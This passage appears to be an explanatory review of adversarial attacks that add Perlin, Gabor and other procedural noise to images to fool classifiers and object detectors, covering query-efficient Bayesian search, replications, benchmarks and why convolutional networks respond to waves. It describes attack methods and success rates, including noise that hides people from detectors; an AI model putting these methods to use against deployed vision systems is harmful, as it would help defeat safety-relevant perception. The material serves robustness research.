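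Neither paper explains what makes an image sensitive. One plausible factor is the network's initial confidence. If the top two classes have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, a small disturbance can swap them, but if the top class has a probability of 0.99, the probabilities would have to change much more. If initial confidence accounted for most of the split, the sensitive images would be those that any disturbance affects, and the split would be little evidence of anything specific to Perlin or Gabor noise.

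### Searching with Bayesian optimisation

Each attempt takes one query, which means sending an image to the network and reading its output. Random sampling ignores how earlier patterns did, so Co and colleagues tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next pattern. The method suits problems where the number of trials is limited and there are only a few numbers to set. Perlin noise has four (λx, λy, Ω and φ).

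Suppose the attacker wants to lower the probability that a network gives to "tabby". The procedure is a loop:

1. Generate a pattern from four parameter values, add it to the image, and record the new probability of "tabby".
2. Fit a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. For any untried parameter values it gives a predicted probability μ and an uncertainty u.
3. Pick the parameter values that promise the most improvement, and go back to step 1.

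The Gaussian process assumes that similar parameters give similar results. A covariance function expresses how similar, and Co and colleagues chose one called Matérn 5/2:

k(r) = (1 + √5 r/l + 5r²/(3l²)) · e^(−√5 r/l).

Here r is the distance between two parameter settings and l is a length scale that the method fits to the data. The correlation is 1 at distance zero, 0.52 at distance l and 0.14 at distance 2l. If one measurement is 0.2 below the model's starting assumption, the model predicts a value about 0.10 below that assumption at distance l and 0.03 below it at distance 2l. The predictions are least uncertain near the settings already tried.

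To choose the next setting, the method calculates the expected improvement. If b is the lowest probability found so far, then

EI = u · [γΦ(γ) + N(γ)], with γ = (b − μ)/u,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and N is the normal density. Say that b is 0.30. One setting has a predicted probability of 0.28 with an uncertainty of 0.02, which gives an expected improvement of 0.022. Another has a worse prediction, 0.35, but an uncertainty of 0.15, and its expected improvement is 0.038. The method tries the uncertain setting, since it has a better chance of a large gain.

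An attacker who uses a model to guide the search for a pattern needs more information from the classifier than one who draws patterns at random. The classifier's top label usually stays the same until the attack succeeds, so the model can learn almost nothing from it. In the experiments on single images, the attacker could see all the class probabilities.

Co and colleagues compared random drawing, Bayesian optimisation and L-BFGS as ways of choosing the noise parameters on Inception v3. L-BFGS estimates the local slope and moves downhill, restarting elsewhere when it gets stuck. The success rates exclude images that the network already misclassified.

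| Noise | Choice of parameters | Query limit | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin | random | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Perlin | L-BFGS | 100 | 19.8 | 71.7% |
| Perlin | L-BFGS | 1,000 | 70.1 | 86.5% |
| Perlin | Bayesian | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin | Bayesian | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Gabor | random | 1,000 | 62.2 | 86.1% |
| Gabor | L-BFGS | 1,000 | 6.0 | 44.7% |
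| Gabor | Bayesian | 100 | 9.8 | 83.1% |
| Gabor | Bayesian | 1,000 | 10.9 | 83.6% |

(For Gabor noise with a limit of 100, the main text of the paper gives 78.3% instead of the 83.1% in its full table of results.)

Bayesian optimisation reduces the number of queries but hardly raises the attack's success rate. With Perlin noise, it succeeds on 91.6% of images in at most 100 queries, the same rate that random drawing reaches in 1,000. With Gabor noise, it does slightly worse than random drawing, even with the same query limit.

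The fivefold reduction in queries, from 36.3 to 7.0, may come mostly from a small number of images on which few patterns work, and random drawing could be nearly as quick on a typical image. For random drawing, Co and colleagues divide 1,000 by the number of patterns that work on an image, then average the results. An image on which half the patterns work counts as 2 queries, but one with a single working pattern counts as 1,000. If 3% of the images had only one working pattern, they alone would add 30 to the average.

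They also used the method to find universal patterns. In this experiment, each query measured one pattern's evasion rate on a small training set, and the attacker needed only the labels. They then tested the best pattern on the 5,000 images from the main experiment.

| Training images | Bayesian, training set | Bayesian, 5,000 images | L-BFGS, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.0% | 71.4% | 69.9% |
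| 125 | 77.6% | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| 250 | 71.6% | 71.2% | 69.7% |
| 500 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 70.8% |

A pattern tuned on 50 photographs works on 71.4% of the 5,000. This follows almost directly from the main experiment, although Co and colleagues call it surprising. The 98th percentile of their random Perlin patterns was 70.2%, so the optimised patterns are about as good as the best 1% or 2% of random ones. Drawing 100 random patterns gives an 87% chance of getting at least one from the top 2%, though it might be hard to identify with only 50 images for comparison. Bayesian optimisation also needed about 100 queries before it stopped improving.

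For Perlin noise, Bayesian optimisation has a small advantage over L-BFGS. L-BFGS did better with 125 training images, and the differences in the other rows are only 1.5 to 2.1 points. The gap is wider for Gabor noise, where Bayesian optimisation reached 57.6% to 62.4% and L-BFGS reached 51.6% to 58.0%.

### The hundredfold gain

The abstract of the 2018 paper claims a 100-fold improvement in queries over existing methods. The comparison is with the bandit attack by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, the most query-efficient black-box attack Co and colleagues knew of. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* that the attack uses queries to estimate the gradient, the direction in which changing the image raises the network's error fastest, and then moves the image that way in small steps. It saves queries by using the fact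 that the gradient tends to be similar from one step to the next and between neighbouring pixels. According to the survey, this reduced the average to 1,117 queries, from about 1,735 for an earlier method.

Co and colleagues ran the bandit attack on the same network and images with the same perturbation budget. The hundredfold gain comes from comparing 8.4 queries for Perlin noise with 888 for the bandit attack, a ratio of 106. But the Perlin noise attack was limited to 1,000 queries and had a 92.8% success rate, while the bandit attack was allowed 10,000 queries and had a 96.9% success rate.

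Both averages also leave out failures, so an attack that succeeds quickly on easy images and fails on the rest has a low average. The lowest average in the earlier table, 6.0 queries, belongs to L-BFGS with Gabor noise, which failed on more than half the images. The last column below includes failures by dividing the total number of queries by the number of successes, assuming the attacker uses the full query limit on each failed image.

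| Attack | Query limit | Success rate | Average over successes only | Queries per success, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian | 100 | 91.6% | 7.0 | 16 |
| Perlin, Bayesian | 1,000 | 92.8% | 8.4 | 86 |
| Bandit | 100 | 36.7% | 29.0 | 201 |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 73.6% | 224 | 583 |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 96.9% | 888 | 1,208 |

For the pair behind the claim, the ratio falls from 106 to 14. It is about 7 if both attacks stop at 1,000 queries, and about 12 if both stop at 100. An attacker who gives up on Perlin noise after 100 queries does best, using 16 queries per success compared with 1,208 for the long bandit attack, but fails on 8.4% of images instead of 3.1%. Perlin noise is clearly the more efficient attack when queries are limited, but the claimed hundredfold advantage holds only for the average over successes.

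The noise reduces the number of queries more than Bayesian optimisation does. Random Perlin patterns need 36.3 queries on average, 24 times fewer than 888, and the optimisation reduces this by a further factor of about 4.

### The small search space

The bandit attack can change each of the 268,203 values in an Inception v3 image separately, while the Perlin attack sets only four numbers. Effective patterns must be common among Perlin patterns for such a small set to work this well. Half of them have an evasion rate above 57.7%, while a random ±16 pattern from the larger space almost always has a rate near 27%. Blocking one strong Perlin pattern would help a defender very little, because the attacker can generate another by drawing four new numbers.

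Searching only four parameters limits how often the attack can succeed. When Co and colleagues raised the limit for Bayesian optimisation from 100 to 1,000 queries, the success rate rose by only 1.2 points. The remaining images, roughly 7%, probably need changes that no setting of the four parameters can produce. The bandit attack has no such restriction, and its success rate kept rising as the query limit increased, from 36.7% to 73.6% to 96.9%.

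An attacker also has little control over which wrong label the classifier chooses. A few patterns cause many images to be misclassified as the same class, such as "window screen", but most patterns produce errors spread over many labels. An attacker who wanted a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign could not assume that a suitable pattern exists.

More parameters would increase the maximum effect the patterns can have on a classifier, and Co and colleagues suggest other colour maps as one way to add them. They also point out that a larger family of patterns might contain a smaller share of effective ones, so drawing them at random would work less well.

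### Independent tests

The main experiment and the Gabor paper come from the same group at Imperial College London, so results from elsewhere carry particular weight. Yan and colleagues, at Tongji University in Shanghai, came closest to a replication in 2021. They tested Gabor and Perlin noise on ImageNet as comparisons for their own patterns, with a budget of 0.0465 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 12 on the scale of 0 to 255. They counted errors against the true label, as the main experiment does. On Inception v3 the results were:

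| Noise | Accuracy | Universal evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 78.0% | 22.0% |
| salt and pepper | 77.2% | 22.8% |
| Gabor | 57.9% | 42.2% |
| Perlin | 53.4% | 46.6% |

Gaussian noise changes each pixel by an amount drawn from a bell curve, and salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels very dark or very light. Neither had much effect on the network, whose error without noise in the main experiment was 22.3%. Perlin noise was again the stronger of the two procedural kinds. Its rate is 11 points below the median reported by Co and colleagues, which is unsurprising because the budget was smaller (12 instead of 16).

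This supports the central finding, but it is not a full replication. Yan and colleagues used fixed settings for each kind of noise (a wavelength of 60 pixels and a sine frequency of 36 for Perlin), so their figures don't show how strong a randomly drawn pattern usually is. In the text, they also report an evasion rate of 49% for two-dimensional simplex noise on Inception v3 at this budget, but the accuracy in their table for the same network and budget implies 27%. It is unclear whether the set-ups differed or one of the numbers is wrong. The Gabor and Perlin figures come from the same table, so if the error is there, they could also be wrong.

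Other groups have used procedural noise as part of a larger attack. *BO-DBA* (2021) combines Bayesian optimisation with several ways of generating a perturbation. It compares Perlin and Gabor noise with traditional interpolation methods, which enlarge a small grid of values to the size of the image, and the procedural noises did better overall. This agrees with the results of Co and colleagues, who also used Bayesian optimisation to search a few noise parameters.

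Thomas Brunner and colleagues used Perlin noise differently in 2019, as Bhambri and colleagues describe. They started from the Boundary Attack, which takes an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original photograph while keeping it misclassified. They drew the trial steps from Perlin noise so that the search would favour low spatial frequencies. In their attack, Perlin noise guides a long search and no single pattern has to cause the error, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of random patterns.

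*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun et al., 2021) also used Perlin noise, as one of ten corruptions in a benchmark of accidental image damage. The benchmark tests whether networks trained for robustness cope with unfamiliar kinds of damage. Mintun and colleagues set the corruption strengths so that a baseline network's average error matched its error on an older benchmark. The benchmark can therefore rank networks, but because they chose its overall error level, that level can't confirm the rates that Co and colleagues found at a fixed limit on perturbation size.

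The direct measurements on classifiers still date from 2018 to 2021 and cover convolutional networks of that time. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI and Meta. These models turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other programs use for tasks such as classification. Common edits, including JPEG compression and brightness or contrast changes, altered the embeddings enough for Liu and colleagues to call the models generally non-robust. Classification accuracy also fell. Newer models can therefore still be sensitive to changes that people would consider minor. But changing a photograph's brightness is very different from covering it with fine bands, and a model could handle one badly and the other well.

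## Tests with other noise functions, object detectors and newer models

Co and colleagues also tried their patterns on YOLO v3, an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a picture and gives each box a class. Classifiers such as Inception v3 only name what is in the picture. Like Inception v3, YOLO v3 is a convolutional network, but it has a different architecture and was trained on different images.

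### Object detectors

They took 1,000 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects in 80 classes, and scaled them to 416 × 416 pixels. They then added 1,000 random Perlin patterns, 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 random-pixel patterns, with ε = 16 as before.

A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box exceeds 0.5. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an overlap of exactly 0.5, so it fails.

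Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Mean average precision, or mAP, averages precision over different levels of recall for each class, then averages the results across classes. A perfect detector scores 1.

Three quarters of the Perlin patterns cut the mAP by half or more. Random pixels left it at about 0.34, with almost no variation between patterns. Gabor noise was weaker than Perlin noise on average, but a Gabor pattern produced the lowest score, 0.09. Co and colleagues don't state the mAP for clean images in their text, so it is unclear how much the random pixels lowered it.

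To see what kind of mistake the noise causes, suppose that a set of pictures contains 100 people. The numbers below are invented for illustration:

| Situation | "Person" boxes | Correct boxes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 80 | 72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| noise hides people | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| noise adds false people | 144 | 72 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

When the detector stops detecting people, recall falls but precision does not, because the few boxes that remain are mostly correct. When it reports people who aren't there, precision falls instead. Badly placed boxes would lower both, since each one counts as a false positive and leaves a real person undetected.

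The results for "person", by far the most common class, are similar to those in the second row. Under Perlin noise, recall and mAP dropped a lot, while precision rose slightly, by less than 0.10. Co and colleagues conclude that the noise masks people, which would matter for surveillance cameras and self-driving cars.

The figures for one class can't show whether the detector missed a person or gave the box another label. If it labels a person "dog", recall falls for "person" and precision falls for "dog". Over all classes, some patterns left precision intact and others lowered it, so masking probably doesn't explain all of the effect. For "zebra", precision, recall and mAP all fell. For "backpack", "book" and "toaster", all three improved, but these classes were rare in the test images, so the improvement may be due to chance.

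Perlin patterns with a higher sine frequency φ harmed detection more. The correlation between φ and each of the three measures was below −0.72. For Gabor noise, the wavelength correlated only with precision, at about 0.4, so broader stripes were associated with fewer false boxes.

A more recent test used YOLOv5, a later detector of the same family. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, added Perlin noise to 999 COCO images of vehicles before trying to remove it again. The noise had the following effect:

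| Overlap required | mAP without noise | mAP with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.278 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.168 | 44% |
| average over 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.289 | 0.164 | 43% |

The drop is about the same whether the overlap requirement is loose or strict. If the noise had mainly made the boxes less accurate, the strict score should have fallen much more than the loose one. So the detector seems to have missed or mislabelled the vehicles, which fits the results on YOLO v3.

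This is weaker evidence than the earlier experiment, though. Song and colleagues tested a single setting (a wavelength of 30 pixels, a sine frequency of 30 and two octaves) with a budget of 30, compared with 16 in the earlier experiment. Their formula also keeps only the sign of the noise, so each value changes by the full budget and the root-mean-square change is about 30, compared with 11 for a sine wave of amplitude 16. They ran no comparison with random pixels, so some of the drop could come from the size of the change.

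### Simplex and Worley patterns

Perlin and Gabor noise are only two of many noise functions. Yan and colleagues tested simplex noise and the cell-like Worley noise. They used budgets of about 4, 8 and 12 on the scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, they applied the patterns to all 50,000 validation images and gave the following universal evasion rates for the largest budget:

| Network | Simplex, three versions | Worley, 50 or 100 points |
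|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 58.5% to 61.2% | 62.1% to 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 53.5% to 54.3% | 61.0% to 61.6% |
| Inception v3 | 49.0% to 50.7% | 59.3% to 63.4% |
| NAS | 35.1% to 36.2% | 39.6% to 41.8% |

A search algorithm designed the architecture of the last network, NAS. Its rates are much lower, but part of the difference may come from higher accuracy on clean images, because all these figures include ordinary errors.

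Yan and colleagues claim that their patterns beat the best earlier procedural noise. They show the Perlin results for these four networks only as a chart, but they print figures for all the noises in a later experiment. The next table gives universal evasion rates calculated from the accuracies in that experiment, which again used a budget of about 12. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes.

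| Noise | Inception v3, ImageNet | ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 22.0% | 8.2% |
| Gabor | 42.2% | 23.8% |
| Perlin | 46.6% | 36.7% |
| Simplex, three versions | 26.7% to 27.3% | 49.5% to 52.1% |
| Worley, 50 or 100 points | 67.1% to 67.7% | 44.0% to 48.4% |

Worley noise does beat Perlin noise on both networks. Simplex noise beats Perlin noise on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is about 20 points behind and hardly stronger than Gaussian noise. The ImageNet result contradicts the claim, and also the rates of about 50% in the first table. The two experiments used different software and possibly different copies of Inception v3, but it is hard to see why a different copy would resist simplex noise so much better and Worley noise slightly worse.

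The CIFAR-10 results contain another sign of a mistake. Yan and colleagues trained four networks for that dataset and report evasion rates between 17% and 39%. The simplex rates for two of the networks, NIN and VGG-19, are identical to the last printed digit in all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance.

The comparison with Perlin noise would be unfair even with correct numbers, because Yan and colleagues varied only the number of octaves, and other settings can make Perlin noise much stronger or weaker. The problem is worse on CIFAR-10, where they reduced the grid step of the simplex noise from 40 pixels to 4 to suit the small images but describe no such change for Perlin noise. With a wavelength of 60 pixels, one cell of the Perlin grid is bigger than the whole image.

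The patterns also differ in more than the noise function. The Perlin noise went through a sine colour map and the simplex noise didn't, so the comparison is partly between bands and soft patches. The Worley patterns contain red dots as well as grey cells, and Yan and colleagues did not test the two separately. Their printed algorithms leave out the step that scales the noise to the budget, which determines how much of the budget each pattern uses. The results do support the claim that a third kind of procedural noise, with neither a gradient grid nor stripes, can mislead ImageNet networks about as well as the first two.

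Yan and colleagues also compared their patterns with optimised ones. With a budget of about 10, their strongest simplex and Worley patterns reached evasion rates of 55.2% and 56.0% on VGG-19, while universal perturbations from three published methods reached between 39.9% and 54.3%. The lowest rate came from the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, using a pattern computed for another network, Inception v1. That method does far better when the attacker has the target's weights, and in the original experiments it changed at least 77.8% of labels at a limit of 10.

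Procedural noise has a clearer advantage when the attacker has the wrong network to work with. Yan and colleagues used three white-box attacks to compute a separate perturbation for each of 10,000 images on Inception v3, where about 90% succeeded. They then gave the same images to VGG-19:

| Attack | Universal or computed per image | Evasion rate on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | per image | 29.2% |
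| BIM | per image | 39.4% |
| MIM | per image | 40.0% |
| Simplex | universal | 61.2% |
| Worley, 100 points | universal | 62.1% |

PGD builds perturbations by repeatedly following the network's gradient in small steps. These perturbations seem to have had almost no effect on VGG-19, since it misclassified 29.4% of clean images in the main experiment.

### Benchmarks that include procedural noise

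Two benchmarks use procedural patterns in opposite ways. ImageNet-C-bar, introduced in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, uses random patterns. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new kinds of image damage and kept the ten whose effects on a network's features differed most from those of an older benchmark, ImageNet-C. Each kind comes in five severities, with no common limit on pixel changes such as ε = 16.

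An ordinary ResNet-50 had these error rates, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Error |
|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 34.3% |
| plasma noise | 71.7% |
| noise of a single frequency | 79.0% |
| concentric sine waves | 84.7% |

ResNet-50 misclassified 25.9% of clean images in the experiment by Co and colleagues, so Perlin noise adds perhaps eight points here. That is small compared with the 77.4% error that one banded Perlin pattern caused in the same kind of network. The two corruptions made of regular waves do much more damage, which would fit the idea that repeated bands cause the harm. But the corruptions aren't matched in strength, so the waves may do more damage because they are stronger.

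Mintun and colleagues also used the benchmark to test seven newer training methods, most of which train the network on distorted copies of its images. The best lowered the average error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 41.0%. On Perlin noise, the seven methods gave errors between 30.3% and 35.3%, compared with 34.3% for ordinary training. On plasma noise, the range was 67.9% to 75.5%, and four of the seven did worse than ordinary training. The error on Perlin noise was already close to the error on clean images, so it had little room to improve, but the error on plasma noise had plenty.

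The other benchmark, from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), optimises its patterns. It tests whether networks trained to resist one attack also resist attacks that their designers had not planned for. One of its attacks uses Gabor noise. The attacker starts from random patches and uses the network's gradient to adjust their direction, bandwidth and other parameters, so this is a white-box attack. It is also targeted, with one of 100 classes as the goal. Another attack adjusts a procedural algorithm for drawing fog in the same way.

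Kang and colleagues test every attack at six strengths. For Gabor noise, they chose these from ten values between 6.25 and 3,200, each double the one before, which are clearly not limits on pixel changes on a scale of 0 to 255. At the weakest strength, a network trained against the attack does nearly as well as an ordinary network on clean images. At the strongest, even that network gets fewer than 25% right, or the picture starts to confuse people. Many of the attacked images are therefore visibly altered.

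The score for one attack is

UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at the six strengths) / (sum of the accuracies of networks trained against that attack).

On a scale where 100 means a network does as well as those trained to resist the attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 14.0 over six attacks, including Gabor noise and fog. The score measures how far the network is from the robustness that training can reach, but it doesn't measure the effect of random Gabor noise.

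Kang and colleagues write that random versions of their attacks affect classifiers "minimally". This seems to conflict with the results of Co and colleagues, whose median random Gabor pattern made Inception v3 misclassify about half the images. But Kang and colleagues illustrate their remark with only a few pictures and give no error rates for it, so it is weak evidence against the rates Co and colleagues measured.

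Researchers still use patterns of this kind. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists accuracy under twelve attacks, including two called Gabor and wood. A network trained against attacks with a limited ℓ2 norm classified 90.0% of clean images correctly, 65.2% under the Gabor attack and 49.2% under the wood attack. A network trained against the wood attack did better on wood (78.8%) but worse on Gabor (35.9%), so robustness to one textured pattern evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to another.

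### Vision transformers and multimodal models

The networks discussed so far in this section are all convolutional, as far as their architecture is known. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. It may therefore respond differently to fine bands, but there is little direct evidence of this.

On ImageNet-C-bar, a small vision transformer had an average error of 41.1% over the ten corruptions, compared with 57.7% for ResNet-50. Mintun and colleagues don't list the transformer's error on Perlin noise separately. Its lower average can't be credited to its architecture, because ResNeSt, a newer convolutional network, had almost the same error, 41.6%.

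Yan and colleagues suspect that attention, which transformers use to exchange information between patches, may protect against noise. They base this on SENet, which had the lowest evasion rates of their four CIFAR-10 networks, from 17.2% to 21.9%. But SENet is a convolutional network whose "attention" only strengthens or weakens whole activation maps, so the result is not evidence about transformers.

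No direct test of Perlin or Gabor noise has come to light for CLIP-type models, which match pictures with text, or for current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Recent robustness studies of such models concentrate on other changes:

- *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) covers eight corruptions from ImageNet-C, including Gaussian noise, blur and changes of contrast, and four white-box attacks.
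- *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) deals with faint changes to an image's frequencies and their effect on the models' descriptions of it.
- *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) describes an attack that bends the picture as if it were printed on wrinkled material. The models it covers were vulnerable to this.
- *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports on two Qwen3-VL models and 21 kinds of change, which fall into geometric, photometric, occlusion and spectral groups.

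These results can't replace a test with procedural noise, because a model's response to some disturbances doesn't always predict its response to others well. The training method that lowered ResNet-50's average error on ImageNet-C by 17 points lowered its error on plasma noise by less than 4. Whether current multimodal models are sensitive to procedural noise is still an open question.

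## Which spatial frequencies change the output

Perlin bands and Gabor stripes both repeat across the image, and both fool convolutional networks far more often than random pixels do. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) argued in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that convolution itself makes networks sensitive to repeating patterns. They built on a proposal by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues that networks behave much like linear functions, so many tiny changes to the input in the right direction add up to a large change in the output. Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that this direction is a sine wave for a convolutional network.

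### Why convolutions are sensitive to waves

Imagine a row of pixels that wraps around, with the last pixel next to the first. The row holds the wave e^(iωx), which is shorthand for a cosine and a sine together, and ω is 2π divided by the wave's period in pixels. At each position x, a filter with the weights wₖ gives the output

Σ wₖ e^(iω(x + k)) = e^(iωx) · Σ wₖ e^(iωk).

The second factor is the same at every position, so the filter preserves the original wave and can only change its strength and shift it sideways. The size of that factor is the filter's gain. Because the convolution acts on each wave separately in this way, it is diagonal in the Fourier basis.

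Take the filter [1, 0, −1], which subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from its left-hand one. Its gain is |e^(−iω) − e^(iω)| = 2|sin ω|. If several layers use the same filter, their gains multiply:

| Input | Gain after one layer | Gain after three layers |
|---|---|---|
| wave with a period of 2 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| 4 pixels | 2 | 8 |
| 10 pixels | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| 60 pixels | 0.21 | 0.009 |
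| random pixels, on average | 1.41 | 4.47 |

If both waves enter with an amplitude of 16, the first layer outputs the 4-pixel wave at 32 and the 60-pixel wave at 3.3. After three layers, the 4-pixel wave is almost 900 times as strong as the 60-pixel wave. The finest stripes vanish because the two pixels that the filter compares always have the same value.

The whole stack is most sensitive to a single wave, so mixing waves doesn't help an attacker. Different waves are at right angles in the space of all images, so their squared sizes add. If half of a perturbation's squared size is in the 4-pixel wave and half in the 60-pixel wave, the overall gain is √(½ × 2² + ½ × 0.21²), or 1.42, compared with 2 for the 4-pixel wave alone. The gain of any mixture is an average of this kind, so it can't exceed the largest gain among its waves.

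In a colour image, each layer also mixes its channels, but separately for each frequency, so the best perturbation is still one wave, with a particular balance of colours. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that this also holds for networks with normalisation layers or shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output.

Real networks are nonlinear. They usually set negative values to zero between layers, which turns a 10-pixel wave into a mixture that also contains a constant and a 5-pixel wave. Which values become zero also depends on the photograph, so the same wave can affect two images differently.

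Many layers also have a stride, which means the filter skips positions. If it visits only every second pixel, waves of 0.1 and 0.4 cycles per pixel produce the same pattern in the layer's output, and the most sensitive direction may combine the two. According to the proof, such combinations contain only a few waves. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges, but most networks surround it with zeros. It also does not cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block.

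Even for a linear network, the most harmful frequency depends on the learned weights, so the argument doesn't determine it. The argument also covers only how much the output changes, not whether the label changes.

### Attacks with a single wave

Tsuzuku and Sato therefore measured the sensitive frequencies directly. They added one wave at a time to a batch of images and counted how many predictions changed. An attacker needs only the top label for this and has two whole numbers to choose, the cycles across and down the image. They picked the frequency that worked best on average over four ImageNet networks and used that one wave on all of them. The table gives the share of changed predictions:

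| Perturbation | Budget | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random pixels | 10 | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| smooth wave | 10 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| hard-edged wave | 10 | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| optimised universal perturbation | 10 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |
| random pixels | 20 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| smooth wave | 20 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
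| hard-edged wave | 20 | 74.1% | 66.9% | 79.0% | 62.5% |

A smooth wave changes about 40% of predictions at a budget of 10 and almost 70% at 20. The optimised white-box perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are stronger.

The wave changes about as many predictions as Gabor noise does. Linear interpolation between the two budgets gives roughly 45% for ResNet-50 and 55% for VGG-16 at a budget of 12. At that budget, the median pattern in the Gabor paper changed 46.8% of predictions on ResNet-50 and 55.5% on VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16. The comparison slightly favors the wave, because it was the best of many and the Gabor patterns were random. Still, scattering the stripes in random patches seems to add little to their effect.

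Middle frequencies were the most harmful on ImageNet. The finest waves had fairly little effect on the networks, much as they have little effect on the output of the filter [1, 0, −1]. The optimised universal perturbations are also strongest at similar middle frequencies, which may partly explain their visible texture.

Neighbouring frequencies had similar effects. Tsuzuku and Sato attribute this to the small size of the filters, because the gain of a filter with only three weights in each direction can't change abruptly from one frequency to the next. An attacker therefore doesn't have to match an exact frequency, which helps explain why patterns with random parameters work so often.

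To check whether convolution is responsible, they also trained a network without it, with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, on five collections of small images. In most cases this network had no sensitive frequencies, which fits the theory. But it was also much shallower than most of the convolutional networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convolution. Convolution also isn't sufficient to make a network sensitive. The best wave changed 95.8% of VGG's predictions on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, but only 0.1% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, even with three times the budget. What a network learns from its training data must therefore matter too.

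### Attacks at low frequencies

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) tested random mixtures of waves instead of single waves on ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They made the mixtures with the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves. They gave random strengths to the lowest frequencies and zero to the rest, then scaled every mixture to the same ℓ2 norm.

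Guo and colleagues found that the noise caused the most errors when they kept only about the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction. This leaves one wave in 64, and the remaining waves all have periods of at least 16 pixels. Noise from the full range, which is ordinary pixel noise, caused the fewest errors. They reason that photographs have most of their content at low frequencies, so networks probably learn to respond to those frequencies.

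Restricting perturbations to low spatial frequencies cut the number of queries to about a quarter for one attack that searches by random steps, and to half for another. But too narrow a range can make an attack less effective. An optimised white-box attack restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequencies succeeded on every image, though it needed 2.5 times the mean squared change that it needed with the full range. When restricted to the lowest thirty-second, it succeeded on only 56% of images.

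In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted an optimised attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of waves each time. Low frequencies always worked best, so their advantage doesn't come from giving the search fewer waves to choose from. The researchers tried ranges of several widths. When they kept 128 of the 299 frequencies in each direction, the "low" range included everything down to a period of 4.7 pixels, and the "middle" range consisted of waves with a period of about 3 pixels in at least one direction. The experiment shows that very fine waves work poorly in an attack, but it doesn't compare 5-pixel bands directly with 50-pixel ones.

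Restricting attacks to low frequencies helped only against defended networks. The main defended network was apparently the same adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 that Co and colleagues used. Unrestricted attacks did much worse on it than on an ordinary network, but low-frequency attacks did about equally well on both. On CIFAR-10, the restriction weakened the attack even against an adversarially trained network. Sharma and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixel images have too few frequencies for the choice to matter.

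Plain Perlin noise, without the sine colour map, is also a low-frequency pattern. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) replaces Gaussian noise with it in a random-guessing attack. The attack draws perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 norm, lowers the norm whenever one causes an error, and stops after 1,000 queries. The paper tests it on 64 × 64 pixel photographs against the five leading defences in a 2018 competition.

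The median norm at the end was 11.15 with Gaussian noise and 4.28 with Perlin noise. Brunner and colleagues report a 63% reduction, though the two medians imply 62%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they do elsewhere in the paper, these norms correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 26 and 10 brightness levels out of 255. Smooth Perlin noise with a budget of 16 produces a root-mean-square change of only about 5 levels. Perlin noise therefore clearly outperforms Gaussian noise of equal norm, but at that budget it would probably fail on more than half of these images, even after 1,000 guesses.

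Using Perlin noise to guide the step-by-step search of the Boundary Attack raised the share of targeted attacks on Inception v3 that succeeded within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%.

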